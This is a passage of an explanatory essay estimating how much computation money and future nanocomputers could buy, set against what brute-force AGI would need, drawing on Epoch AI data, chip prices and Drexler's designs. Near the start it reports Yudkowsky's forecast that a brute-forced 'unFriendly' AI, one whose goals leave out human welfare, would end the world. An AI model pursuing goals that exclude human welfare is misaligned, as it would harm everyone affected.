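# Reaching artificial general intelligence by brute-force computing: how to estimate what cheap hardware could supply and how much would be needed

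## The claim that enough cheap computing power would produce AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. According to the brute-force idea, if computing power became cheap and dense enough, someone could produce AGI by sheer quantity of computation, with little understanding of how intelligence works. Whether this would work depends largely on how many arithmetic operations a budget can buy and how many would be needed to produce AGI. For chips already on sale, anyone can work out the first number to within a factor of about two, but estimates of the second differ by many powers of ten.

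Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, made a compact version of the claim in "Total Nano Domination", an essay he published on 27 November 2008 during a long written debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The essay is about nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, and whether the first group to master it could get ahead of everyone else. Towards the end, Yudkowsky imagines states racing to run "uploads", software copies of human minds, on nanocomputers (proposed computers with logic parts of molecular size). He writes that he does not really believe in this scenario. He forecasts instead that somebody will use such a machine to "brute-force an unFriendly AI", and that the world will end soon afterwards. "UnFriendly" is his term for an AI whose goals leave out human welfare.

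Yudkowsky makes the remark in passing, calling it a separate issue, and gives no figure for what such a machine could do or for what the AI would need. His other essays from the same debate explain some of his thinking. On 3 December he described programmers with partial insight or none, who find tricks that work and end up with a mind duller than their own but much faster. On 7 December, in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", he listed five popular plans for building AI without understanding it, including matching the brain's operations per second, typing in a vast stock of common-sense facts, and evolving an intelligence by simulated natural selection. He thought that evolution would work eventually, given perhaps a computer the size of the Moon, and that copying a brain part by part would work too, but he considered planning this way a bad habit, a matter of "hitting the AI problem with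 a really big rock". Hanson answered that some systems may just be a mass of details, and that anyone waiting for powerful insights should ask how often such insights arrive.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made a related claim more recently. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he still holds a view he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which is that clever new techniques matter little and a few basic inputs matter a great deal. Raw computing power is first on his list, but the list has six other items.

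### Operations, rates and powers of ten

A floating-point number stores a fixed number of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, so one format can hold both 0.00031 and 310,000. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". People who estimate computing needs mostly mean additions and multiplications, and they abbreviate one such operation as a FLOP. Multiplying two lists of three numbers pair by pair and adding up the results takes three multiplications and two additions, or 5 FLOP.

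FLOP/s is a rate, the number of floating-point operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip many AI companies have used for training, has a peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At that rate it would do 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both the rate and the total, and a reader who confuses the two for a year-long run will be wrong by a factor of about 30 million, the number of seconds in a year.

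An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^38 is 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillion times, larger than 10^26. Multiplying powers of ten only requires adding their exponents, so 10^15 FLOP/s sustained for 10^7 seconds (a little under four months) gives 10^22 FLOP. A factor of two is only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so an error of that size hardly matters when the gap is 12 orders of magnitude.

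Training compute is the computation used to create a model, and run-time compute is the computation used each time the model runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives rules of thumb for language models. These models consist of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and they handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training it takes about 6. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so it needs about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token at run time, while its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting arithmetic alone, one H100 working at 40% of its peak could run the model at nearly 500 tokens a second, although the chip's memory is too small to hold it. Training the model would have taken the same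 chip about 3,000 years, and Meta used 16,384 of them.

A machine fast enough to run an AI may therefore be far too slow to create one, and many disagreements about brute force confuse these two tasks. Yudkowsky suspected that a midsize computer cluster, correctly programmed, could do high-grade thinking faster than a human. This is consistent with his example of the Moon-sized computer, because the cluster runs a well-designed mind, while the Moon-sized computer has to find one by blind search.

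The boundary between training a system and running it is less clear when the system learns from its own play. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move to look ahead through possible continuations and only about 10^11 FLOP to learn from that move. More than 99% of the computation used to make it was therefore the kind a finished player does. Erben and colleagues count all of it as training because it all went into producing the final model, and an estimate of the computation needed for AGI should do the same.

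### The argument in three premises

Let S stand for the supply, the total operations someone can obtain, and R for the requirement, the total that a given method needs. The argument then has three premises:

1. A budget buys S operations in a stated time.
2. Some method yields AGI for R operations, and S is at least R.
3. People can set that method up without first solving the problem it is meant to solve.

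If all three are true, a group with enough money could produce AGI while understanding little about it. Any one of them can be false even if the other two are true.

**The budget.** The supply is a product of four terms:

S = (operations per second per dollar) × dollars × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the advertised peak rate that a real job achieves. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language-model training, because chips wait for data to move through memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Suppose, for round numbers, that an installed chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s costs $50,000. Each dollar then buys 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. A billion dollars' worth of these chips, running for a year (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) at 40% utilisation, supplies about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A rental price per chip-hour already includes time, so dividing the budget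 by that price gives the total chip-hours, and multiplying by the length of the project would count the time twice.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same product without the money, multiplying the number of chips by seconds, peak rate and utilisation. In one worked example, a company trains a language model for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

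Any of the terms can make the premise false. The price per operation may be for a machine nobody has built, as it was with Yudkowsky's nanocomputers. Time is also limited. Erben and colleagues report that large training runs usually last two to four months, and they think a run of more than a year is unlikely. The amount someone could spend in theory is a poor guide to what they will spend. Amodei believes in computing power about as firmly as anyone, yet Fortune (2026) reports that he keeps Anthropic's spending below that of its larger rivals because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

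R is defined only for a particular method. The first plan on Yudkowsky's list shows how easily people overlook this. Its proponents estimate the brain's operations per second, buy a supercomputer that runs at the same rate, and run the best available neural network on it. This matches the brain's rate at run time, but they don't explain how the network would become intelligent or how much computing that would take.

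A method can also exist but need more computing power than anyone could supply. The crudest method is to write out every possible computer program and test each in turn. There are 2^n programs of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the work. A trillion-fold increase in computing power, the kind of leap people hope for from nanocomputers, would lengthen the programs one can search through by only 40 bits, or about five characters of text. Nobody who takes brute force seriously proposes this method, but it shows that even vastly more computing power can help very little, depending on what the computer does with it.

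A search needs some way to recognise success. In chess, the rules define checkmate, and a program can verify it instantly. No comparable rule exists for general intelligence, so someone who wants to evolve it has to build a simulated world and decide which creatures in it survive. If designing that world well takes a working theory of intelligence, the method still requires the theory it was supposed to make unnecessary, even if S exceeds R.

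Amodei's seven items are a fair guide to how much people still have to set up in current practice. Two of them, raw computing power and length of training, are already in the supply formula. People have to provide the other five, which are the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, an objective the system can keep improving at, and two measures for keeping the calculation numerically stable. Hanson raised the same worry much more forcefully in 2008, calling it "pure fantasy" that raw data fed into the right architecture would give human-level intelligence. He thought an AI would have to inherit a large part of what humans have already worked out. Training on enormous quantities of human writing partly meets that requirement. It also makes this less of a brute-force method than it looks, because the data contain a great deal of human thought that did not have to be produced by computation.

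Even if this premise is false, AGI might still be possible, because people might come to understand intelligence and use that understanding to build it. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that intelligence can be understood in principle, partly because past claims that something was beyond scientific understanding have a very poor record. AGI built this way might need far less computing power, but it would not be evidence for the brute-force argument.

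### Brute force and ordinary engineering

An engineer designing a bridge uses a computer to check a structure she already understands. Someone using brute force supplies a test of success and relies on a large amount of computation to find something that passes. Most real work falls between the two. Yudkowsky's example is the 1997 chess match between IBM's Deep Blue and the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue searched the raw tree of moves and replies, while Kasparov searched what Yudkowsky calls the compressed regularities of chess, the patterns that let a strong player ignore nearly every legal move. But Kasparov also searched through moves, and Deep Blue's programmers had built a good deal of chess knowledge into it.

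Methods differ in how much they gain from extra computation. Michael Vassar, a participant in the 2008 discussion, had observed that people seem to gain chess rank in proportion to the hours they study, whereas a search program needs exponentially more time for the same gains. The program's strength grows with the logarithm of computing power C, so every tenfold increase adds the same amount. Yudkowsky then supposes an AI between these two, for which ten thousand times the computing power gives ten times the "optimization velocity", roughly its speed at finding improvements. If that relation held throughout, output would grow as C^(1/4), and a trillion-fold increase in hardware would yield a thousand-fold increase in output. The exponent is a guess he offered for illustration, and nobody had measured it. It is still useful because it represents how much the builders have understood. It is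 near zero for blind search and rises as the method exploits more of the problem's structure.

Understanding and hardware can therefore substitute for each other, at least over some range. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says Bostrom holds that more hardware makes brute-force techniques more likely and reduces the understanding needed to build machine intelligence. In the notation above, R falls as insight grows, and a larger S lets people succeed with less insight. "Brute force" then refers to methods that rely mainly on a large S. There is no agreed threshold for what counts as brute force, so anyone who uses the phrase in an estimate should say how much human design and human data the method includes.

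### The order of an estimate

The steps below go from the most reliable estimates to the least reliable, and then compare how much computing power cheap hardware could supply with how much AI would need.

1. Fix the target, the budget and the deadline. Some forecasts concern "transformative AI", which their authors define by its effect on the world, and a requirement for that is not automatically a requirement for AGI.
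2. Work out S for hardware that is on sale. This is the firmest part. The European Commission asks companies to estimate their training compute to within 30%, and Erben and colleagues report that counting from chips and counting from model size agree to within a factor of two.
3. Treat future hardware separately, and check any proposed machine against the physics of energy and heat. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, advises forecasting how much computation a dollar will buy in preference to the particular design that will deliver it, since economic incentives bear more strongly on the former.
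4. Name the method before writing down any figure for R, and say whether the figure is for training or for run time. The brain's activity suggests a rate for running a mind, the history of evolution a total for finding one.
5. Give R as a range in powers of ten. A single number here hides most of what the estimator does not know.
6. List what the method needs besides operations, such as data, a test of success or a simulated world, and judge whether anyone could supply it without already knowing how to build AGI.
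7. Compare the method with real training runs, which give some evidence of what each extra power of ten has bought so far.
8. Compare S with R, carrying the whole range of each into the comparison, and discount the result by the chance that the method fails for some reason other than a shortage of computing power.

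## Counting the operations that money buys today

Most of the terms in the supply formula are harder to fill in than they look, even though chip makers publish peak rates and cloud companies publish prices. A company can truthfully give two rates for one machine that differ by a factor of 500, and a billion dollars buys nearly four times as much computing under one accounting method as under another.

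### What an advertised rate means

A chip's peak rate is the number of operations it would do each second if all its arithmetic units were always busy. Each number format has its own peak. Circuits that multiply short numbers are smaller, so a designer can fit more of them on a chip, and short numbers also take less time to fetch from memory. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits per number doubles the throughput, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models and hardware. Nvidia's H100, which peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, therefore reaches about 2 × 10^15 on 8-bit ones.

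The faster formats are less accurate. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits and a 16-bit number two or three, while a 4-bit format has only sixteen possible values. People who simulate physical systems often need 64 bits because rounding errors build up over a long calculation. Neural networks tolerate much coarser numbers, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits down to 8 or 4. Epoch AI thinks they have little or no room to go further. Chip designers now cater to AI developers and give 64-bit arithmetic very little space. The H100's 64-bit peak is about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a fifteenth of its 16-bit peak rather than the quarter expected from the halving rule.

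Sparse arithmetic can double the advertised rate again. If two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, recent Nvidia chips can skip those multiplications, and Nvidia often advertises the resulting rate. Ordinary training doesn't benefit because it uses dense arithmetic, which multiplies every number, including zeros.

Zettascale10, a system that the cloud company Oracle announced in October 2025, shows how far apart these measures can be. Oracle advertised a peak of 16 zettaFLOP/s, or 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second, which it reached by adding up the 4-bit peaks of as many as 800,000 Nvidia chips. In the 64-bit arithmetic that supercomputer rankings use, the system comes to about 32 exaFLOP/s, or 3.2 × 10^19. Dividing Oracle's figure by 800,000 gives 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s per chip, which is Nvidia's 4-bit rate with sparse arithmetic. Taking out the sparsity and then applying the halving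 rule gives the rates in between:

| Way of counting Zettascale10 | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 4-bit, sparse, peak | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| 4-bit, dense, peak | 8 × 10^21 |
| 8-bit, dense, peak | 4 × 10^21 |
| 16-bit, dense, peak | 2 × 10^21 |
| 16-bit, dense, at 40% utilisation | 8 × 10^20 |
| 64-bit, peak | 3.2 × 10^19 |

Putting the headline figure into the supply formula without adjusting for utilisation would overstate the machine's possible contribution to a 16-bit training run by a factor of 20, while using the supercomputer figure would understate it by a factor of 25. Dense 16-bit arithmetic is a sensible common unit, and anyone who expects 8-bit training to be sufficient can double the result.

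### What a chip achieves on a real job

Meta reported 38% to 43% utilisation for Llama 3.1 405B, near the middle of Erben and colleagues' range, so 40% is a fair assumption for a large, well-run job.

A chip serving a single user can spend most of its time waiting for memory, because it has to read all of the model's parameters to produce each token. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100's memory delivers about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second, so reading the whole model takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, which takes 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak 8-bit rate. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. An operator can recover much of this time by serving a few hundred users at once, since each reading of the parameters then produces a token for every user.

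Nvidia's H200 has the same processor and peak FLOP/s as the H100 but more and faster memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an essay from the venture capital firm Wing VC, puts the H200's throughput on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at up to 1.9 times the H100's. That is a best case, but it shows that peak FLOP/s can be a poor guide to how fast a chip runs a model. Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and for communication between chips.

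This problem affects training less because the chips process a lot of text each time they read the parameters. FLOP/s is therefore a decent guide to training, provided the brute-force method resembles language-model training, which consists almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers, as these chips are designed to do. A program that simulated a world full of creatures, each with its own small brain and doing something different, would spend far more of its time fetching data and determining what to calculate next. Its utilisation might well be 5% or 1%, so an estimator who assumed 40% would overstate the supply by a factor of 8 or 40.

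### The price of the hardware

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database compares chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate for dense 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The ratio is usually about the same at 16 bits, because most chips speed up by about the same factor when they go from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. One H100-equivalent can therefore stand for 10^15 FLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic.

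The H100 came out in 2022 at $34,000, but Epoch AI uses an average of $25,000 in its sales estimates. Dividing its prices by its performance figures gives the cost of an H100-equivalent for several chips that were on the market in 2024:

| Chip | Price per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
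| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.32 | $9,500 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | $15,000 | 0.35 | $42,000 |

The prices differ nearly tenfold, but an outsider can't always choose the cheapest. Google's price is what it pays the companies that help make its own chips, and Amazon also designs the Trainium2 for itself. Huawei's customers pay more partly because American export controls keep better chips out of China. Anyone could buy AMD's MI300X for well under half of Nvidia's price per advertised operation. Yet Epoch AI estimates that AMD sold about 94,000 of them in the third quarter of 2024, while Nvidia sold about 790,000 H100s and H200s. Buyers presumably expected to get more useful work out of Nvidia's chips than the peak rates suggest, because Nvidia's software is better.

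The chip is also only part of the cost. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components lists networking, ordinary processors to manage the AI chips, storage, cooling, power equipment, a building and land as the other things a working site needs. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. That comes to about $50,000 and 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

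The power figure fits well with other evidence. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI finds that a data centre typically needs about twice as much power as its chips. The $50,000 figure is less certain. Much of New Carlisle runs on Trainium2 chips, and at the price in the table, 700,000 H100-equivalents of them would cost only about $4 billion, an eighth of the total. Either Amazon pays more for its chips than Epoch AI thinks, or the site cost less than $35 billion, or the equipment around the chips is surprisingly expensive. Epoch AI is least confident in its Trainium estimates. For a site full of Nvidia chips, $50,000 would mean that the chips make up half the cost, which is more plausible. The $50,000 figure is probably right to within a factor of two.

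Electricity adds little to this cost. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, drawing 1.6 kilowatts for a year costs about $1,100. Getting a gigawatt grid connection is much harder than paying for the power.

### Owning and renting

The hardware outlasts a one-year project, so the full purchase price overstates what a year of computing costs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip data puts the typical lifespan of a chip at three to six years. Developers stop using chips for their largest models somewhat earlier. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Spreading $50,000 evenly over four years and adding electricity gives a cost of about $13,600 a year, or $1.55 an hour, for the owner of an H100-equivalent. This leaves out interest, staff, repairs and idle time.

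We can estimate what a large customer pays to rent computing power from OpenAI's reported spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. It also estimates that the company's computing power grew over that year from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. The average for the year was therefore around a million, depending on how steadily capacity grew, which puts the price at about $1.75 to $2.05 per H100-equivalent per hour. As expected, this is a little more than an owner's costs.

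Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a chip-hour had risen by about 30% in 2026, which would bring OpenAI's rate to roughly $2.50. Some customers pay more. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. If the deal covered only Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent. The real figure must be lower because Anthropic also gets part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI suspects that it is still paying a large premium.

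### What a billion dollars buys in a year

These prices give three answers, all for dense 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

| Arrangement | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Build a site and write it off after one year | 20,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Rent at $2.50 an hour | 46,000 | 5.8 × 10^26 |
| Own the hardware and count one year's depreciation and power | 74,000 | 9.3 × 10^26 |

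Building a site and writing it off after a year treats the hardware as worthless, though it still has value. The cheapest arrangement requires $3.7 billion up front, the cost of installing 74,000 H100-equivalents. For most purposes, the rental figure is the best to use. At that rate, a dollar buys about 5.8 × 10^17 FLOP of useful work, and a billion dollars buys slightly more than the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for the training of xAI's Grok 4.

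A company with a billion dollars in total could not spend all of it on computing, because it would also have to pay salaries and other costs. In a January 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that chips and computing time made up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which it had a breakdown. Allowing for this lowers the rental figure to about 3.4 × 10^26 operations.

Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, a gain of roughly 30% a year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes a little over eight years. Epoch AI also notes that the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100, Nvidia's flagship of 2016. The long-run rate would give only a factor of five over the six years between them, so the trend is a safer basis for a forecast than this pair of chips. Some of the past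 gain also came from moving to lower precision, which developers cannot keep doing. The trend describes hardware prices, and rents can move differently. The cost of an operation on rented chips rose during the first months of 2026.

### The cost of owning a zettaflop

In January 2026, George Hotz, whose company tiny corp sells small AI computers, published a blog post titled "Will I ever own a zettaflop?" The answer depends heavily on whether "zettaflop" means a total number of operations or a rate per second. As a total, it is 10^21 operations. A single H100 at 40% utilisation performs that many in 29 days, and renting it for that long costs about $1,700.

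Performing 10^21 operations per second takes a million H100-equivalents, measured by their peak speed in dense 16-bit arithmetic. At New Carlisle's costs, that hardware would cost $50 billion and draw 1.6 gigawatts. By Oracle's method, which counts peak speed in sparse 4-bit arithmetic, the same rate takes an eighth as much hardware. That is 50,000 chips of the kind in Zettascale10, which would cost about $6 billion and draw about 200 megawatts.

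For a wealthy individual to buy the 16-bit version for $10 million, it would have to become 5,000 times cheaper. Its price would have to halve about twelve times, which would take 31 years at the long-run rate. The 4-bit version would take about 23 years. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles about every 2.7 years, so after 31 years the 16-bit machine would still draw around 600 kilowatts, as much as several hundred homes. These estimates assume that both trends last for three more decades, which the physics of silicon chips may not allow.

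### The world's stock of AI chips

The most that anyone could obtain today is everything there is. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The yearly total follows directly:

20,000,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s = 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s

2 × 10^22 FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10^7 s ≈ 6 × 10^29 FLOP at peak

6.3 × 10^29 FLOP × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP at 40% utilisation

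This is a count of chips sold, and buyers need time to install them. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The yearly total would then be 2 × 10^29 or 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP. The sales estimates are also uncertain, since most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for particular chips and quarters span a factor of about two. The estimates cover only the five largest designers of AI chips and don't subtract chips that have worn out. None of these corrections would change the total by close to a factor of ten.

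No single company can use more than a fraction of this. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents made up 10% to 15% of the chips then running. If OpenAI stopped serving customers and gave every chip to one project, the chips would do about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. Google owned about a quarter of the world total, but its cloud business rents out or otherwise uses much of that.

By mid-2026, the stock had grown to an estimated 31 million H100-equivalents. Sales had reached about 12 million by mid-2025, and Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing power then grew 2.6-fold in a year. A calculation from quarterly sales gives the same result. Chip makers sold about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and if sales kept growing at their recent pace, they sold about 5 million and then 6 million in the next two quarters. This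 agreement only checks the arithmetic, because both calculations use Epoch AI's sales data.

Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, a report for the trade publication Digitimes, gives figures that suggest a larger stock. More than 60 very large data centres have a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power, which implies a world total of 44 million. But some of these sites are still under construction, so the 12 million may include chips that nobody has installed yet, which would make the total too high. With 31 million H100-equivalents, a year's work comes to about 10^30 FLOP at peak and 3.9 × 10^29 at 40% utilisation. The second figure is 0.2 orders of magnitude above the 2.5 × 10^29 for the end of 2025, which is still accurate enough for comparisons that span many powers of ten.

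### How fast the supply is growing

Epoch AI published three growth rates in the autumn of 2026, and they measure different things. In October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate was about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

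The rate of 2.6 that Li published in November is for the whole stock, measured in 8-bit operations per second. If quarterly sales keep growing at a constant rate, the stock ends up growing at that rate too, which is why 2.5 and 2.6 are so close. Li's main finding was a 4.6-fold rise in the capacity to run AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. That capacity grew faster because newer chips have improved in memory and communication as well as in arithmetic. The 4.6 rate matters to someone who already has a model and wants to run many copies. The relevant rate for a method that has to create an AI by sheer quantity of arithmetic is 2.6, which means a tenfold increase about every two years and five months.

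Most of the growth in computing power comes from higher spending. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, while the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Together, these give growth of about 2.2 times a year (1.3 × 1.7). Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Spending cannot keep growing by 70% a year for long from that level unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. If spending levelled off, the stock of computing power would still increase, but the amount added each year would grow only as fast as chips became more cost-effective.

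### Why a large purchase would raise the price

The supply formula treats the price as fixed, which is reasonable for a billion dollars. At $50,000 per H100-equivalent, a billion dollars buys 20,000, a thousandth of the stock at the end of 2025. A hundred billion dollars would buy 2 million, more than OpenAI's fleet at that time and half of what chip makers sold worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. A trillion dollars would buy 20 million, as many as chip makers had ever sold, so nobody could place an order that large at the going price.

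Manufacturers can't expand quickly to meet such an order. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make the fast memory the chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers can expand. Epoch AI thinks memory was perhaps the tightest limit in late 2025. At the time, an executive at the memory maker Micron said the mismatch between supply and demand was the worst they had seen in 25 years in the business. Demand for AI chips was already pushing up prices for phones, cars and game consoles, which use memory from the same companies.

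Supply does respond to demand to some extent. Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. But a new buyer would have to outbid existing customers, who also want more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

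Chips already in use are no easier to get. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and they either use it themselves or rent it to customers. A new buyer has to outbid some of those users. Suppose, for illustration, that users cut their consumption by half a percent for every 1% rise in price, and that no new chips arrive in the meantime. The price then varies as the inverse square of the amount they keep. Taking a tenth of the world's chips would raise the price by about 23%, since (1/0.9)^2 is 1.23, and taking half would quadruple it.

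Nobody knows how much a very large order would raise chip prices, though new factories would reduce the increase over several years. For budgets above some tens of billions of dollars, an estimator should work from the number of chips the buyer could get before the deadline, rather than dividing the budget by today's price.

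## Estimates for molecular-scale computers

A trillion-dollar order would exceed what chip makers can deliver, so people who expect a sudden leap in computing power usually have nanocomputers in mind. Nobody sells nanocomputers, so they have no published peak rate or price, and engineers estimate their performance from physics. They design one part in enough detail to calculate its size, speed and heat output, work out how many parts make a processor, and then estimate how many processors someone could power and cool in a given space.

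The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Eric Drexler's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which he expanded into the book *Nanosystems* the following year. His computer is mechanical. Electronic parts would probably be faster, according to Freitas (1999) in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, because electrons weigh about a thousandth as much as the lightest atomic nuclei. But mechanical parts are easier to understand and model. *NASA applications of molecular nanotechnology* (Globus, Bailey and colleagues, 1998), a survey for the American space agency, treats Drexler's result as a loose lower bound on what molecular nanotechnology could compute, though this bound holds only if people can build such machines.

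### How sliding rods compute

Drexler's basic part is a knobbed rod about one nanometre (a billionth of a metre) wide that slides lengthwise in a channel. A second knobbed rod crosses the first at right angles. The first rod's position determines whether its knob blocks the second rod or leaves it free to slide. One position stands for 0 and the other for 1, so one bit controls another, much as the voltage on a transistor controls a current. Two input rods and an output rod can form a NAND gate, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1, and engineers can build any logical function from NAND gates alone.

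A register, which stores one bit, works like a ball in a box with a movable barrier across the middle. To erase the bit, the machine lowers the barrier, lets the ball move freely, and then pushes it to the 0 side with a spring-loaded rod. That push turns a little work into heat. To write a 1, the machine uses an input rod to push the ball against the spring before raising the barrier, and it can recover most of the energy later.

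A gate takes up about 16 cubic nanometres, and a rod switches in about 0.1 nanoseconds. Drexler's benchmark processor has a million gates, 100,000 rods, 10,000 registers and a flywheel that stores energy between strokes. It fits in a cube 400 nanometres across, carries out about 10^9 instructions a second and uses about 60 nanowatts. That is 1.7 × 10^16 instructions per second per watt, which Drexler rounds to 10^16.

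The energy figures are consistent. Each gate loses about 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, so a million gates lose 1.3 × 10^-17. Erasing a bit at room temperature dissipates at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules (the Landauer limit), so 10,000 registers that each erase one bit per cycle lose another 2.9 × 10^-17. Together these losses imply about 2.4 × 10^16 instructions per joule, close to Freitas's figure of about 2 × 10^16. The registers account for more than two-thirds of the loss, even though there are a hundred gates for every register.

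### Operations per cubic centimetre

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay about nanotechnology had looked for estimates of nanocomputers' FLOPS per cubic centimetre, found none, and asked for some. Another reader replied that FLOPS were a poor measure of computing performance. The first reader asked again for numbers, and suspected that the attraction of these machines was their low power consumption, which would mean they could be stacked in three dimensions without overheating.

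Drexler's book contains what the reader needed. He calculated that coolant flowing through pipes that branch into ever finer pipes, somewhat like blood vessels, could remove about 10^5 watts from a cubic centimetre. Therefore:

10^16 instructions per second per watt × 10^5 watts = 10^21 instructions per second

Heat limits how densely the processors can be packed. A cubic centimetre packed solid with the benchmark processors would hold about 16 trillion of them and execute 1.6 × 10^22 instructions a second, but it would give off nearly a megawatt. With 10^5 watts of cooling, processors can fill only about a ninth of the space.

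The cooling figure is less certain than the gate sizes. An online table, *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies*, lists Drexler's system at 10 kilowatts per square centimetre. If heat can leave through all six faces of the cube, the system can remove 60 kilowatts, close to the figure above. If heat can leave through only one face, the cube can execute only about 10^20 instructions a second.

Multiplying the number of gates that fit by their switching speed gives far too large an answer. A cubic centimetre has room for 6 × 10^19 gates, each of which could switch 10^10 times a second, making 6 × 10^29 switching events a second. This is 600 million times the answer above. Most of the difference comes from the million gates each processor needs, and the rest from the longer clock cycle, the space for other parts and the limit on cooling.

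Globus and colleagues probably overstated the speed of a desktop computer of Drexler's design by a factor of a million, by writing MIPS (millions of instructions per second) where they meant instructions per second. They give its speed as 10^18 MIPS, or 10^24 instructions a second, and call this about a million times the power of the largest supercomputer of 1997. But that supercomputer did roughly 10^12 operations a second, so the comparison fits 10^18 instructions a second. Drexler's efficiency figure gives the same speed for a 100-watt machine.

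In the same 2008 discussion, Yudkowsky guessed that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity, "or something like that", could run a large population of uploads. A megawatt would power about 10^22 instructions a second. Ten cubic centimetres of Drexler's hardware could perform that many, so nearly all of the cubic metre would be unnecessary.

### Why an instruction is not a FLOP

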